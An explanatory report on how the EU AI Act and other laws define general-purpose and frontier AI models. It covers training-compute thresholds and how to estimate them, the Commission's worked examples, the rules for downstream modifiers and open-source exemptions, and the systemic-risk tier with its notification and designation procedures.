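# How laws and procurement rules define general-purpose AI

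## What the definitions are for, and the terms they use

General-purpose AI is the European Union's legal term for AI models such as Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, which can draft a contract, fix a computer program or explain a blood test although nobody built them for any one of those jobs. A *general-purpose AI model* is one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. The term entered law with the EU's AI Act of 2024. South Korea and the American states of California, New York and Illinois have since passed statutes that cover the most capable of these models, and other governments address them through guidance, purchasing rules and technical standards. All of these governments want special duties to apply to only some models, so they need definitions to identify which ones.

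The duties cost money and staff time. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out what the AI Act requires. A company that supplies a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some relief for open-source models. Suppliers of the most capable models must also test them for large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. Most of these duties make little sense for a firm that trains a small model to sort invoices.

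Other fields of law handle the same problem with numerical thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group advising the state, gives two American examples. Federal labour law exempts businesses with under $500,000 in yearly revenue from certain record-keeping, and the Federal Reserve gives extra scrutiny to banks with $250 billion or more in assets. Regulators can find a bank's assets on its balance sheet, but there is no such figure for how dangerous a model is, so lawmakers have to pick something measurable that stands in for danger.

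Any stand-in will cover some models that the rule was not meant for (*over-inclusion*) and miss some that it was meant for (*under-inclusion*). In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, from August 2026, Michelle Lopes Maldonado describes over-inclusion as a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. It also spreads a regulator's few experts over more companies. Under-inclusion lets a risky model escape the rules that lawmakers wrote for it. One badly chosen test can produce both errors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that a rule based on head count could miss a small but influential developer like China's DeepSeek while covering a large, long-established company that is only trying out AI.

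### Models, systems and developers

AI laws usually attach legal duties to a model, a system or a company, and that choice determines who has to carry them out.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic records and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents for definitions of "AI model" and "AI system". They propose that a *model* consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses those numbers). A *system* is the model plus other parts, including an interface that takes requests and returns answers. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains a GPT model. The *developer* is the company that trains the model, whether or not it also sells the system.

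The distinction has already mattered in disputes. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It blamed the app's makers rather than the underlying model because other parts of the app had led the model to produce the material. Italy's data protection authority faced the opposite problem in 2023, when it banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train the GPT-3.5 model. The authority lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures to the service, but Sun and colleagues point out that the data may already have been embedded in the model, and changing the service could not remove it.

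Newer products further complicate the distinction between models and systems. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) notes that OpenAI Codex and the open-source OpenClaw are systems that let a model operate a computer. Rules written for models will not cover these systems, though they carry risks of their own.

Drafters do not always distinguish between "model" and "system". *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, defines an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system". Sun and colleagues trace most official definitions back to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whose own texts did not clearly distinguish the two terms. Sun and colleagues also found 83 definitions of systems and related terms, but only 43 of models.

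### General-purpose, foundation, generative and frontier

*Foundation model* is the usual American term for a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. In practice it applies to nearly the same models as the EU's "general-purpose AI model".

*Generative AI* is defined by what it produces (text, pictures, sound, video), regardless of how many tasks it can do. Singapore's framework for generative AI uses this criterion, so it would cover a small tool that only makes cartoon portraits, even though that tool is not general-purpose. It would not cover a broadly capable model that produced no such content.

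*Frontier* is the least settled of the four terms. Loosely, it means the most capable models of the moment, and the list changes every few months. In American state law it means a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold most foundation models don't reach. The two senses can give opposite answers about the same company without either being wrong. Sexton's memo of May 2026 lists seven frontier models, including Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) applies California's 10^26 threshold to outside estimates of training and concludes that France had no frontier developer as of July 30, 2026.

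### Counting training compute

The 10^26 figure is an amount of *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step on numbers of the kind computers use for decimals. The FLOP count in these laws is a total, unlike the FLOP per second that chipmakers quote as a measure of speed.

Nobody counts the steps one by one. For most language models a short formula comes close:

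**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

C is training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations.

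- A model with 1 billion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens of training text needs 6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^23 FLOP. That is around the level at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.
- A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × 7 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is some sixty times as much, yet still below the 10^25 at which the EU presumes large-scale risk, and about a sixteenth of the American states' figure.

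Because the formula multiplies a model's parameter count by the amount of its training data, size alone is a poor guide to which side of a threshold a model falls on. The Commission's guidelines include a worked example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Another model in the guidelines, with only 600 million parameters, took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

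The formula suits *dense* models, which use every parameter on every token. A sparse model uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token, so P should count only those. A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission gives the example of an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours. If the chips have a top speed of 300 trillion operations per second and run at half of it, the total is again about 10^23 operations. The Commission accepts either method, as long as the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent.

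People disagree about which computing operations belong in the total. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates private synthetic training data must count the computing used to generate it, including for samples it discards. The developer does not have to count failed experiments. If it uses *distillation* (training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one), it also does not have to count the computing used to train the larger model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting that computing too, and warns that leaving out abandoned branches of a project would let developers hide much of their work from oversight.

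*Inference compute* is the computing a model uses after training, when it answers. Many recent models do better on hard problems when they have more of it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that none bases a duty on inference compute.

### Four kinds of test

Compute is one of four main ways to decide what a rule covers.

| Test | What it measures | When the developer can know | What it costs to check |
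|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | Before training, from the budget | Little for the developer; an outsider needs records from the data centre |
| Capability | What the model can do, such as finding security flaws in software | After training, at least in part | A lot: expert testing, often with no agreed method |
| Intended use | The use that the supplier states for its product | When the supplier writes its documents | Little: someone reads the documents |
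| Size of developer | Revenue, staff or spending | From the yearly accounts | Little, though affiliated companies complicate the sum |

Another option is to count a model's users, as the EU already does for large online platforms. This number is available only after release, and the developer of an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run, may never learn it.

A developer needs to know early whether a rule covers its model, because after release it cannot go back and handle the training data differently. Outsiders also need to be able to check whether a developer is covered. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies judge for themselves whether they were covered. The result was "null compliance", in which many companies published nothing and nobody outside could tell which of them were breaking the rule.

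Compute does well on both counts, which largely explains why lawmakers like it. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds that compute correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type. The biggest training runs also cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold leaves out small developers without a separate exemption.

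Researchers disagree about whether compute thresholds are good enough. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some support well-designed thresholds, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and some would use them only together with measures closer to the risk itself. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, calls compute "an excellent initial filter" and sees capability testing as a promising complement. The California group reached much the same view. Filtering by compute is a sensible way to save money, since only models above the threshold need expensive tests. But it helps only if the dangerous models are above the threshold, because nobody tests the rest. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.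 It would almost certainly have fallen below the 10^26 threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed the same month o1-mini was released.

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that lawmakers can yet test capability directly instead of using a proxy, because researchers still dispute which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. Such properties are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather cover companies that spend above some yearly amount on AI research or computing, which, unlike head count, separates an AI laboratory from a supermarket chain with a chatbot. California combines two tests, applying its strictest duties only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to the wording quoted in the California Department of Technology's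 *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

The intended-use test takes the least effort to apply and is the easiest for a regulated company to influence, because the company writes the evidence itself. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that, under the AI Act, a system's purpose is what its supplier states in the instructions, sales material and technical documents.

### How often governments define the class at all

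Many governments regulate general-purpose AI without using any of these tests. The best count comes from a survey by Schwab and colleagues, which covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Japan, the United Kingdom, Kenya and Peru. It leaves out the United States and China, which host the leading developers. Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance. They used AI tools for much of the extraction, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. The researchers accepted only original texts and excluded defence rules, court rulings and companies' voluntary promises. They included texts that defined general-purpose AI or a recognised part of it, such as generative AI, or that dealt with risks specific to such models.

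Of the 101 texts that qualified, 42 define the class and 59, or 58 percent, do not. The 42 texts contain 52 definitions from seventeen jurisdictions. Peru, South Africa and Switzerland have none.

Definitions are less common in legally binding texts than in non-binding ones. Only five of the 20 binding texts include one: the EU's AI Act, South Korea's framework law and its enforcement decree, an Australian online safety standard, and a resolution on AI in Brazil's courts. Of the 81 strategies, guidelines and other non-binding texts, 37 do.

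Some of these missing definitions are harmless. The fifteen binding texts without a definition include a Peruvian criminal statute and Britain's Online Safety Act. A criminal ban on AI-made abuse images applies whichever model made them, so its drafters don't need to define a class of models. The 58 percent figure therefore overstates the drafting problem. A missing definition does harm when a rule puts duties on the companies that build or supply models, because they cannot tell whether the rule applies to them.

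The definitions that do exist are often loose. Twenty-seven define the term "generative AI" and only eight define "general-purpose AI". Just over two thirds don't mention the ability to do many kinds of task, which is what makes a model general-purpose. Half describe a model and four describe a system in the EU's sense, while eight use the word "system" but list properties of a model. The EU scores best on the survey's checklist, but Schwab and colleagues built the checklist partly from the AI Act and acknowledge that this favours the EU.

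Only the EU and South Korea add a numerical threshold and a power for officials to designate particular models. In the other fifteen jurisdictions with a definition, a company has to judge whether its model fits a description.

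## The EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model

Article 3(63) of the AI Act describes a general-purpose AI model without setting a numerical threshold. The figure that companies check first, 10^23 FLOP of training compute, comes from guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission will follow these guidelines when it enforces the rules for such models, but they are not legally binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the article authoritatively, so a developer whose model is near 10^23 FLOP has to study both the article and the guidelines.

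### Article 3(63), phrase by phrase

The definition starts with "an AI model" and adds that this includes models trained on a lot of data "using self-supervision at scale". Self-supervision means that the model learns from data people haven't labelled with the right answers, for instance by guessing the next word of a text. The word "including" makes this an example, so models trained in other ways can also meet the definition. Lawmakers explained their reasons in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that help courts interpret it. They wrote in *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act that the definition should be based on a model's "key functional characteristics", meaning what the model can do.

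The model must display **"significant generality"**. The Act does not define this term, but Recital 98 gives the closest guidance. It says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on "a large amount of data", should count as general. The Act does not specify how much data is required.

The model must also be **"capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks"**. "Capable" refers to the model's ability, regardless of how it is marketed. A company that sells a broadly capable model only as a legal assistant still has a general-purpose AI model, although the stated use matters for the rules on finished systems. "Competently" excludes models that do many things badly. "Distinct" is harder to apply, because nobody has said how to count tasks. For example, translating from French and translating from German could be one task or two.

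The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", whether developers sell access over the internet, offer a download or hand over a physical copy.

The model must be one that companies can build into **"a variety of downstream systems or applications"**. This phrase excludes little by itself. Hospitals, courts and broadcasters can all build the same transcription model into their software, yet it performs one task. *General-purpose AI models*, a web page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes these models as ones that "can be deployed for various purposes". That summary is a little too loose, because it also fits the transcription model. *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, an April 2025 draft from the European Commission's AI Office, calls generality and the range of tasks "the decisive question".

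The last phrase excludes models used for **research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market"**. This exclusion depends on timing. A laboratory can train and test a very large model without owing the duties, but if it then releases the model in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, the exclusion ends. Research models have no exemption as a class. (Separate rules cover models that a company keeps in-house.)

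*Recital 99* of the EU AI Act gives large generative models as the typical example of a general-purpose AI model, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude clearly qualify. The example is little help to a firm with a two-billion-parameter model and a modest budget, and the Commission acknowledged that the article defining the term gives such a firm no specific criteria to check.

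### Why the Commission chose 10^23

The Commission decided that it could not list tasks that every general-purpose model must perform, because the possible uses are too varied. In April 2025 the EU AI Office judged that benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, were too immature to classify models reliably. It also wanted a test that small companies could run themselves.

The Commission's final guidelines use training compute as a criterion. Compute reflects the amount of training data, which Recital 98 does not quantify. Under the guidelines, a model should count as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The language may be written or spoken, and the Commission counts computer code as text.

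The European Commission says that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it considers that no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of abilities. It also includes picture and video generators because they can produce many kinds of visual material, though it accepts that their range of abilities is usually narrower.

The April draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. Its drafters had looked at the compute used to train models with about a billion parameters, and several of their examples used less than 10^23 FLOP. The Commission later noticed that academic groups and research non-profits had trained those models purely for research, and decided they were unrepresentative of the models the Act was meant for. The final guidelines instead rely on eight unnamed, widely used models. Their training compute ranges from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and only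 one is below 10^23.

For a model with a billion parameters, this raised the threshold from about 1.7 trillion tokens of training text to about 17 trillion. The change spares many small developers. It also shows how much the threshold depends on the sample, since the Commission based it on the compute that commercial developers typically used to train small models in 2025. The Commission did not test what models above and below the threshold could do.

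When the guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had found at least 201 models that met the compute threshold and another 126 that possibly did.

The Commission's compute threshold does not always agree with Recital 98. The guidelines' example of a 3.8-billion-parameter model is below the threshold, but its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens. Most people would call that a large amount of data, so the model would probably count as general-purpose under the recital but not under the threshold. The 600-million-parameter model is above the threshold but has fewer than the one billion parameters given in the recital. A court would probably give more weight to the Act and its recitals than to the Commission's threshold.

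The Commission allows for such conflicts. It "exceptionally" excludes a model that meets the criterion but lacks generality or cannot do a wide range of tasks, and includes one that fails the criterion but is general and can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a short public summary, leaves out these exceptions and presents the compute figure and the types of output as if they were the whole definition.

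At this level a developer has no duty to notify anyone. It assesses its own model, and the Commission may disagree later.

### The Commission's own examples

The guidelines give one example of a model inside the definition and nine examples of models outside it. The table combines two of the nine, both of which edit existing images.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
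|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad text from the internet and elsewhere | 10^24 | Yes | Likely yes |
| Language model that cannot do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No, too little compute | No |
| Speech transcriber | 10^24 | Yes, it generates text | No, narrow |
| Text-to-speech reader | 10^24 | Yes, it generates speech | No, narrow |
| Image upscaler, or a tool that fills in damaged images | 10^24 | Yes, in the Commission's view | No, narrow |
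| Chess or video-game player | 10^24 | No, wrong kind of output | No, narrow |
| Weather or physics model | 10^24 | No, wrong kind of output | No, narrow |
| Music generator that works from prompts and lyrics | 10^24 | Yes, sung lyrics count as speech | No, narrow |
| Sound-effects generator whose speech is poor | 10^24 | Yes, it generates speech | No, narrow |

Eight of the nine excluded models used ten times the threshold, so a developer with a big but specialised model has good grounds for treating it as outside the definition. But each exclusion is conditional. The transcription model is excluded only if transcription is all it does well. Its developer can't rely on the example if the model can also summarise a meeting, translate it and answer questions about it.

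The entry for the image upscaler looks like a drafting error. The final criterion covers models that generate images from text, and an upscaler generates them from other images, so it should fail at the first step. The example made sense in the April draft, where the criterion covered any model that generates images. The Commission seems to have narrowed the criterion but kept the old reasoning, though the upscaler falls outside the definition either way.

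In April the EU AI Office suggested that a model trained only on computer code might not count as general-purpose, because coding is a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines drop this example too, and they count code as text. A large coding model therefore meets the criterion, and its developer has no example to cite in its defence. The developer can still argue that the model is narrow, but that argument is weaker if the model can plan a project, write documentation and run other software.

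None of the ten examples shows the exception working in the other direction, with a model below 10^23 that counts as general-purpose after all.

### Three harder cases

Suppose a company distills a small language model by training 3 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens generated by a much larger model. The training takes 6 × 3 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12, or 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a third of the 10^23 threshold. Neither the larger model's training nor the generation of the tokens adds to this total, because for the 10^23 threshold the Commission counts only computing that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. Its rule on private synthetic data applies only to the higher 10^25 threshold.

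The small distilled model therefore fails the criterion, however capable it is. If it can translate, summarise, write code and answer questions competently, it still meets the definition in Article 3(63), and the Commission could use its "exceptionally" clause to treat it as a general-purpose model. But distillation is a common way to make small models, so using the clause for every capable distilled model would make the exception routine.

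Whether a distilled model is covered may also depend on who distils it. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. On that reading, a company that distils its own covered model is still working on a covered model, while a rival that trains an identical small model on the large model's published answers has made a new model that falls below the threshold for coverage.

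Under the Commission's example, a music generator that makes songs and does nothing else well is not a general-purpose model. A purely instrumental generator is even further outside the definition, since it produces no language. But this reasoning fits poorly with the Commission's treatment of image generators, which it counts as potentially general-purpose because the variety of their pictures can serve many distinct tasks. A music model can produce advertising jingles, film scores and lullabies, yet the Commission calls that one narrow set of tasks. Recital 99 lists audio alongside images and video, and nothing in it suggests that audio should count for less.

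The distinction between images and music has some merit, because people use pictures to explain machinery, design furniture and sell houses, and music has fewer practical uses. But it depends on a judgement about usefulness that neither the article nor the guidelines spell out. A developer whose audio model sings, narrates audiobooks and holds a conversation should not rely on the music example.

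A weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP falls outside both the Commission's criterion and the article, because it generates no language or pictures and performs only one task. A model of the same size trained on proteins and DNA could predict the shapes of molecules, estimate the effects of mutations and design new enzymes, and drug companies, seed breeders and universities could all build it into their own software. Its output fails the criterion, although the Commission does not say whether a DNA sequence counts as text because it consists of letters. Whether the model falls under the article depends on whether those uses are distinct tasks or variations on one, and a biologist and a lawyer might well disagree about that.

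The classification matters more for biological models than for music models. The EU's extra duties for models with systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, so a biological model that could help someone make a dangerous virus would be exempt if it were too specialised, however capable it was in its field. If its developer combined it with a language model so that scientists could question it in English, the combined model would generate language and could meet the criterion, even though its biological knowledge would be much the same.

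### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

The Act puts its duties on the *provider*, which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Many companies fine-tune someone else's model, meaning they train it further. The Act gives no test for when such a *downstream modifier* becomes the provider of the modified model.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The practical sign of such a change is that the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

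Take the model from the previous section with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which needed 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A legal software firm trains it further on 10 billion tokens of court rulings:

- the firm's training takes 6 × 7 × 10^10 × 10^10, or 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP;
- one third of the original compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

The firm has used 0.2 percent of the training compute that would make it a provider. Because the number of parameters stays the same, the threshold depends only on the amount of text. The firm would need 5 trillion tokens to reach it, a third of the original 15 trillion, and few organisations have that much data.

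The April draft would have treated this firm differently. It set a fixed limit of roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the 10^22 threshold it then proposed, and the firm would have exceeded it. A fixed limit is stricter for anyone who works with large models, because training on the same court rulings takes more compute when the model has more parameters. The Commission switched to a fraction so that the rule would treat large and small models alike.

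The original developer may not have published its compute. If the modifier cannot reasonably be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it either, the guidelines supply a substitute:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk (a third of 10^25);
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model (a third of 10^23).

Using the substitute threshold can change whether a modifier becomes a provider. Suppose a company takes a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and trains it on another trillion tokens of Polish text. The original training took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10^23. The Polish training takes 4.8 × 10^22, so the company does not become a provider. But if the company cannot find out how much text the original developer used, the threshold falls to 3.3 × 10^22 and the company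 becomes a provider. The substitute is lower than the true third whenever the original training took more than 10^23 FLOP. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to find the real figure, although the original developer is under no pressure to help them.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has lighter duties than the original developer. It must document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the modifier must meet all the duties for models with systemic risk.

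When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original developer's online service, it can be unclear which of them is the modifier. The Commission decides case by case and regards control of the model's parameters as an important factor.

The one-third rule is a weak guide to danger because someone can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests with very little computing, and the modified version may then pose quite different risks. That could count as a significant change in systemic risk under the Commission's general principle, even though it would take far less than a third of the original compute. In April 2025 the EU AI Office was working on the assumption that no downstream modification significantly changed systemic risk. The European Commission expects few modifiers to meet the criterion for now and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

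### The open-source exemption and how charging ends it

An open-source model can still count as a general-purpose AI model, but Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the Act exempt its provider from three duties. The provider does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for companies that build on the model or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

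Developers who release exempt open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Lawmakers justified the exemption by arguing that an open release already lets outsiders see how a model works. The Commission points out that outsiders still can't necessarily see what data the developer trained the model on, or whether the developer respected copyright.

A model qualifies as open source only if its developer publishes its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it, and the licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. Many licences that people call open fail this test. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires a special licence once a product has more than a certain number of users. The developer may still ask for credit, require that people share modified versions on the same terms, and forbid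 uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the limits are proportionate and do not single out particular groups.

The developer must also not make money from access to the model. The Commission reads this broadly:

- A developer that lets academics use the model free but charges businesses loses the exemption.
- So does one that offers the model only on its own website and shows advertisements there, even though visitors pay nothing.
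- Compulsory support contracts have the same effect.
- Collecting users' personal data as a condition of access counts like a payment, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security.

A developer can publish its model for anyone to download and still sell optional extras, such as technical support, additional tools or a premium version. By the same logic, it should be able to sell access to the model on its own servers, because customers who do not want to pay can download the model and run it themselves. The stricter April draft treated paid technical support as charging for the model, except between very small businesses. The final text suits the usual business model of open-source software companies much better.

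A developer that starts charging loses the exemption and takes on the three duties again, but the model remains a general-purpose AI model.

### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the definition of a general-purpose AI model, which lawmakers wrote in 2024 as Article 3(63). The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27. In the Act's list of definitions, it rewrites "safety component" and adds two categories of smaller company. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the amendments do not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models.

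The guidelines also appear to be unchanged. *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide that the law firm DLA Piper keeps updated, still dates them to July 18, 2025, though it lists other Commission guidelines published as late as July 20, 2026. Mayer Brown dates them to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but it seems to be describing the 2025 document, since the text has the same 10^23 threshold.

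On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

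## The EU's higher tier for models with systemic risk

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with *systemic risk*, the EU's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, by Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, counts 25 requirements for general-purpose models in the law as it entered into force in August 2024. Most of them only require companies to disclose information. The few that require other action, such as testing a model or protecting it from hackers, mostly apply only to the higher tier.

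### A relative standard and a fixed figure

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of July 27, 2026, a model qualifies for the tier if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This standard rises whenever somebody builds a better model, and the Commission confirms in its guidelines that the level is not fixed. Neither the article nor the guidelines specify how many models count as the most advanced.

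Article 51 adds a figure that companies can check. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. Lawmakers chose compute because they considered it "one of the relevant approximations" for capability at the time, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page. The figure only creates a presumption, since a model above it may turn out to lack such capabilities and one below it may have them.

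Lawmakers expected the European Commission to specify benchmarks for measuring high-impact capabilities directly, but it does not appear to have done so yet. For now, the Commission considers a developer obliged to report a model only if the model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP or if the developer modifies someone else's high-impact model heavily enough to become its provider.

If a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and finds that it performs as well as the best models on the market, the model has high-impact capabilities and belongs in the higher tier from that moment. Under the guidelines, the developer does not have to notify the Commission. But Article 52 of the Act requires notification whenever a model has high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute, so a cautious developer would notify the Commission anyway.

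### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or after it learns that it will. Companies plan their computing well ahead of a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start. An estimate above the threshold starts the two-week period. If the estimate is below it, the developer must keep monitoring its compute, including after release, in case later training raises the total above the threshold. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the developer reached it.

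Along with the notification, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, most obviously because the model is not among the most advanced despite its compute. The developer has to supply evidence, such as benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them. The Commission also advises the developer to describe the model's size, training data and expected use of tools. The Commission will weigh this information against how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so the case is easier to make for a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP than for one at 10^26.

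Safety measures do not exempt a model from the higher tier. The Commission considers that a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses systemic risk, which its provider must keep managing. This makes sense, since otherwise a company could leave the tier by promising the precautions that the tier requires.

The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the developer's argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day it informs the developer, who must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission plans to reject the argument, it must first send the developer a draft decision and allow a response.

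The Commission can also bring a model into the tier by *designation*, meaning an individual decision about that model. It can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. There are two situations in which it may do this:

- A developer failed to report a model that it should have reported. The extra duties then apply retroactively, from the moment the model gained high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can fine the developer.
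- A model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of a high-impact model, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The duties then start when the Commission informs the provider.

In the second situation, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months and every six months after that. The European Commission's *Article 52* page says each request must contain reasons that have arisen since the designation.

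### The Annex XIII criteria

Annex XIII lists criteria for the Commission to consider but gives no formula for combining them. The first three, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. The Commission can use the cost, duration or energy consumption of training in place of compute, which helps when a developer keeps its FLOP count secret.

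The later criteria concern what the model does and who uses it. The copy of the annex on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the model's types of input and output (such as biological sequences), its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of registered end users.

Under the annex's only numerical threshold, the Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The threshold is low for a market with millions of businesses, and a mediocre model could reach it quickly through a popular cloud service. But the presumption covers only one criterion, and Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment, so reaching the threshold does not by itself put a model in the higher tier.

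It is an open legal question whether wide use alone, without frontier capabilities, could place a model in the higher tier. Recital 111 suggests that it could, since it treats "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. An article normally prevails over a recital, so a provider that challenged a designation based only on user numbers would have a decent case.

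*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, argues for taking a model's reach into account. A chatbot with a slight political slant does little harm to one user, but it could shift public debate if millions of people consult it every day, even if it is much less capable than the best models. Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They consider these harms less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, but much more certain, because people already use the models widely.

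They would measure reach by the number of people who interact with a model directly, and larger providers would report figures monthly. This seems better than counting registered businesses, since a business user may be anything from a single consultant to a company running a service with a million customers.

### Changing the threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by *delegated act*, a measure that adjusts details of an EU law without a full new vote and takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object. It can also add benchmarks and revise the Annex XIII criteria this way. The amendments of July 2026 did not change the figure.

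Article 51 requires the Commission to update the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more companies afford 10^25 FLOP, which is a reason to raise it if the tier is meant only for the most advanced models. The Commission would have to decide whether to keep covering a certain level of capability or a small group of leaders. The relative definition in Article 3(64) supports covering the small group.

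### What counts as training compute

For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission's general rule is that developers should count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. The annex to its guidelines gives examples:

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run on a large body of data (*pretraining*) | Tests of the model, including attempts to make it misbehave |
| Later training, such as fine-tuning | Experiments that only taught the staff something |
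| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is open to the public |
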